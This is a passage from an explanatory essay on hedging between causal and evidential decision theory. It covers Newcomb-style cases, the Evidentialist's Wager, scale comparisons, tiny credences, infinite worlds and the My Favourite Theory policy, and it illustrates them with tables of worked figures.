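Choosing in this way hedges against the possibility that one's preferred theory is wrong, especially when little is at stake according to that theory. There is some evidence that people do this. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, observe that someone with absolute confidence in the dominance argument would take both of Newcomb's boxes even if the transparent one held a single dollar, while someone equally sure of the evidential calculation would leave the transparent box behind even if it held up to $800,000 (assuming the predictor is right 90% of the time). Few people would stick to either choice at such extremes. Nozick concluded that it would be "unreasonable to place absolute confidence" in any one line of reasoning about such cases.

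MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the observation with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Risking a million lives for gum seems absurd, so most readers will want to take one box. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses. The opaque box holds another million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Here, leaving the visible doses behind seems absurd. Yet in both cases the evidential theory favours taking one box and the causal theory favours taking two. MacAskill and colleagues also report that in a study they helped to run, people were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher relative to the causal ones.

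Hedging could also explain why people's intuitions seem to follow causal decision theory in some cases and evidential decision theory in others. MacAskill (2016) argues in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* that it explains why people react differently to the smoker and to Paul, who could press a button that kills all psychopaths. With the utilities used earlier, smoking is better by 1 according to causal decision theory and worse by 5 according to evidential decision theory, so a hedger smokes unless her credence in evidential decision theory is above 1/6. Pressing the button is better by 45 according to causal decision theory, if Paul uses his initial beliefs, and worse by 890 according to evidential decision theory, so a hedger refuses to press if her credence is above about 4.8%. Someone with a credence of 10% would smoke but not press the button, as many people think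 they should. If hedging explains the intuition about Paul, the intuition may show only that people are unsure of causal decision theory, not that the theory is false.

But a simpler explanation of why the sums matter is that people may suspect their choice does influence what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright compare the set-up to a stage show in which the predictor also works as a magician and somebody is thumping around under the stage. A causal decision theorist who had even a 0.1% credence that a trick filled the box only for one-boxers would have enough reason to take one box, and with gum in place of the $1,000 a far lower credence would be enough. She would still take the visible million doses in the other case. So a slight suspicion of trickery would lead to the same choices as hedging between theories.

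*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* supports this explanation with two studies of Newcomb's problem. Most participants took one box in the first study, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. Some people may still hedge between decision theories, but this result makes people's sensitivity to the sums of money weak evidence that they do.

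### Reasons to hedge

Other arguments don't depend on what people usually choose. MacAskill and colleagues describe cases with boxes of money in which one theory ranks the options equally and the other does not, and the stars example can make the same point. Suppose the stars are worthless. Under causal decision theory it doesn't matter what the civilisation does with them, while under evidential decision theory holding back is better by 80. Even a civilisation that is 99% confident in causal decision theory loses nothing by holding back. Now suppose the stars are worth 80. Both acts are worth 90 under evidential decision theory, but taking the stars is better by 80 under causal decision theory, so even a convinced evidentialist loses nothing by taking them. The right choice seems clear in each case, but neither theory alone recommends both.

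MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a $5 book, sent back from the year 10,000, that proves which decision theory is correct. The reader is about to make a choice on which several lives depend, so buying the book seems sensible. But evidential decision theory ranks paying $5 and then taking one box below just taking one box, and causal decision theory ranks paying and then taking both below just taking both. If the reader ought only to do what the correct theory ranks highest, she ought not to buy the book, whichever theory is correct. They conclude that some sense of "ought" must take her doubt into account. This doesn't yet show that she should give more weight to the theory with more at stake, but if her doubt matters, it is hard to see why the size of the possible loss wouldn't matter too.

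### The Evidentialist's Wager

With 90% accuracy and one civilisation, hedging favours restraint only if the civilisation takes evidential decision theory fairly seriously. The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument that a much smaller credence is enough for anyone who cares about others. Four of its five authors came up with it independently of one another. It has three premises:

1. An agent should give evidential decision theory some credence, because well-informed people who have thought hard about the question accept it.
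2. The universe probably contains very many agents who resemble this one and face similar choices. The agent's choice is evidence about theirs, so they raise the stakes under evidential decision theory. It has no effect on them, so they leave the stakes under causal decision theory as they were.
3. If much more is at stake under one theory, and the agent's credences in the two theories aren't too far apart, it should do what the high-stakes theory recommends.

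MacAskill and colleagues work this out for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box holds one dose of a cure and the opaque box may hold ten. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives according to evidential decision theory and worse by one life according to causal decision theory. An agent with only a 1% credence in evidential decision theory should still take both boxes if she is alone, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. For taking one box to match taking both, the evidential advantage of 8.8 lives would have to be 11.25 times larger. It reaches that size if there are 1,025 other agents who are each one percentage point more likely to take one box when she does. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, given an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

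The same thing happens with the stars. Suppose the civilisation cares as much about other civilisations' prospects as about its own, and that the 10 it gains by taking the stars is what remains after it has counted the loss to those who object. Elsewhere, n civilisations face the same choice before judges of their own, and each is one percentage point more likely to hold back if this one does. When one of them holds back, that is good news worth 70, just as it is here. The evidential gain from restraint is then 70 × (1 + 0.01n), while the causal loss is still 10:

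| Other civilisations | Evidential gain from restraint | Causal loss | Credence in the evidential theory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 140 | 10 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | about 700,000 | 10 | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 1 billion | about 700 million | 10 | about 1 in 70 million |

A civilisation stays in the top row, however large the universe is, if it cares only about its own admission or if its choice is no evidence about what others choose. If its choice isn't even evidence about the verdict it receives, both theories favour taking the stars, so it has no need to hedge between them.

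### Can one scale measure both theories?

The table treats 70 under one theory and 10 under the other as amounts of the same thing. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty know that such comparisons can be hard. If one moral theory forbids killing one person to save five and another requires it, neither provides a common unit for comparing the wrongness of the killing with the value of the lives.

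MacAskill and colleagues reply that decision theories are easier to compare because they don't disagree about what is valuable. An admission is worth 100 to the civilisation under both theories, which differ only in the probabilities they multiply it by. Tarsney (2017) takes a similar view in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, arguing that comparisons between rival moral theories should rest on the theories' content.

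A critic could still object that the shared scale may unfairly favor the evidential theory, just as a similar choice of scale would favor total over average utilitarianism. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. If we set their scales so that they agree about a world with one person, more is at stake on the total view in every larger world, so the total view almost always determines the choice.

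The shared scale doesn't favour the evidential theory by design, because correlation can also lower the evidential stakes. In one example, you can win money for a good charity in a Newcomb problem, with $10,000 in the visible box and perhaps $20,000 in the other. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the sums and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Under the evidential theory, taking one box is better by $9,600 without the twin but by only $4,800 with him. Under the causal theory, taking both is better by $10,000 in either case. Whether the scale favours the evidential theory therefore depends on facts about the world, namely whether many agents are correlated and their successes are welcome.

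The critic could propose another scale, on which the gap between the better and the worse act is always the same size. The number of other civilisations would then be irrelevant, and the agent should choose restraint only if its credence in the theory that recommends restraint is above one half. But this scale also makes a stick of gum count for as much as a million lives, which is the result hedging was meant to avoid.

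### Should tiny credences decide?

In the bottom row of the table, a civilisation that is 99.999% sure of causal decision theory should act against it. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. One can accept that a 10% credence should influence a decision and still deny that a credence of one in 70 million should determine it.

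Most people who have studied the question don't have a credence that small. Almost a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured one box, although not all of them are evidentialists. The third premise also covers only credences that aren't too far apart. However, small probabilities can also come from uncertainty about the facts. Suppose the civilisation has a 5% credence in evidential decision theory, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a billion others are correlated with it as in the table and a 99% chance that nobody is. Restraint wins easily, but almost entirely because of the 0.05% chance that evidential decision theory is right and the billion others are correlated. Someone who thinks that rational agents may ignore such small chances can reject the advice here and still accept all three premises in a more ordinary case.

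Another reason for caution is that if credences of one in 70 million count, the civilisation has to consider every strange theory it gives that much credence, including theories on which taking the stars is better by an enormous amount. It can't assume that these theories cancel out or that the stakes are higher under evidential decision theory than under all of them.

The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite. There would be infinitely many exact copies of the civilisation, and the total value would be infinite whether they all held back or all took the stars. A simple sum therefore couldn't rank the two. MacAskill and colleagues use a principle that compares expected value within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. One act is better if, beyond some size, it has the higher expected value in every region. As the region grows, the evidential stakes increase without limit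 while the causal stakes stay at 10, so *any* credence above zero in evidential decision theory is enough to favour holding back. But the principle's ranking can change when the same people, with the same welfare, swap places. It therefore conflicts with the plausible idea that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Views consistent with this idea leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare, and MacAskill and colleagues claim only that people who want to avoid this will probably accept the wager.

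### Agents who do the opposite

Some civilisations may be less likely to hold back if this one does. If each of them has an effect of one percentage point, as in the table, the evidential gain from restraint falls to zero when they outnumber the positively correlated civilisations by 100. Then only the causal theory favours either option, so the civilisation should follow it and take the stars. If the margin is larger, the evidential theory also recommends taking the stars.

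MacAskill and colleagues think that positive correlations are much more common, because an agent with no reason to think itself special should expect others like it to do as it does. They add that anyone who doubts this should still expect an imbalance, since an even balance among so many agents would be a striking coincidence. If the civilisation has 10% credence in evidential decision theory, a surplus of only 29 positively correlated civilisations is enough for it to favour restraint. Among billions of civilisations, the balance would rarely fall between a deficit of 100 and a surplus of 29. The argument is persuasive unless the correlations are all close to zero.

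Correlated agents with hostile aims may be a bigger problem, because they need not be contrary. Some civilisations that reason like the agent might use admission for purposes the agent finds terrible. If enough of them would do so, evidential decision theory would favour taking the stars, because restraint would be evidence that these civilisations were being admitted. Under the wager, the agent should still follow evidential decision theory, but that would no longer mean holding back.

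### Following the most likely theory

Someone who is 80% confident in causal decision theory could just act on it. Philosophers call this policy My Favourite Theory. It doesn't require a common scale for comparing the theories, and it can't lead her to give up the stars for the sake of a theory she thinks is false.

It also avoids an oddity of hedging. Suppose a civilisation is equally confident in the two theories and faces two separate choices, with different judges and a different admission worth 100 at stake in each. The first star cluster is worth 1 and the second is worth 70. Hedging tells it to leave the first and take the second. But causal decision theory says to take both clusters and evidential decision theory says to leave both, so the civilisation knows that it is making a mistake whichever theory is right. Here are the losses, compared with the best choice under each theory:

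| | Loss if causal theory is right | Loss if evidential theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Take both clusters | 0 | 89 |
| Leave both clusters | 71 | 0 |
| Leave the first, take the second | 1 | 10 |

Making a small mistake for certain seems much better than taking an even chance of making a large one. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against My Favourite Theory, the policy of following the theory one thinks most likely to be right. Their argument covers normative uncertainty in general, including moral uncertainty, and they recommend averaging the theories' valuations when that is possible. The policy's result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose an agent gives 40% to evidential decision theory and 30% to each of two versions of causal decision theory. The policy would have her follow evidential decision theory, though she is 60% sure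 that some causal theory is right.

Still, nobody can be certain that My Favourite Theory is wrong, and this leads to a regress. The civilisation is now also unsure how to handle its doubt about the two theories of choice. If it averages the two ways of handling that doubt according to what is at stake, it assumes that hedging is right, and if it picks the likelier one, it assumes that My Favourite Theory is right. A third rule for deciding between them would be open to doubt as well. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and don't claim to solve it. They argue that if an altruistic agent should hedge, it should generally do what evidential decision theory recommends.
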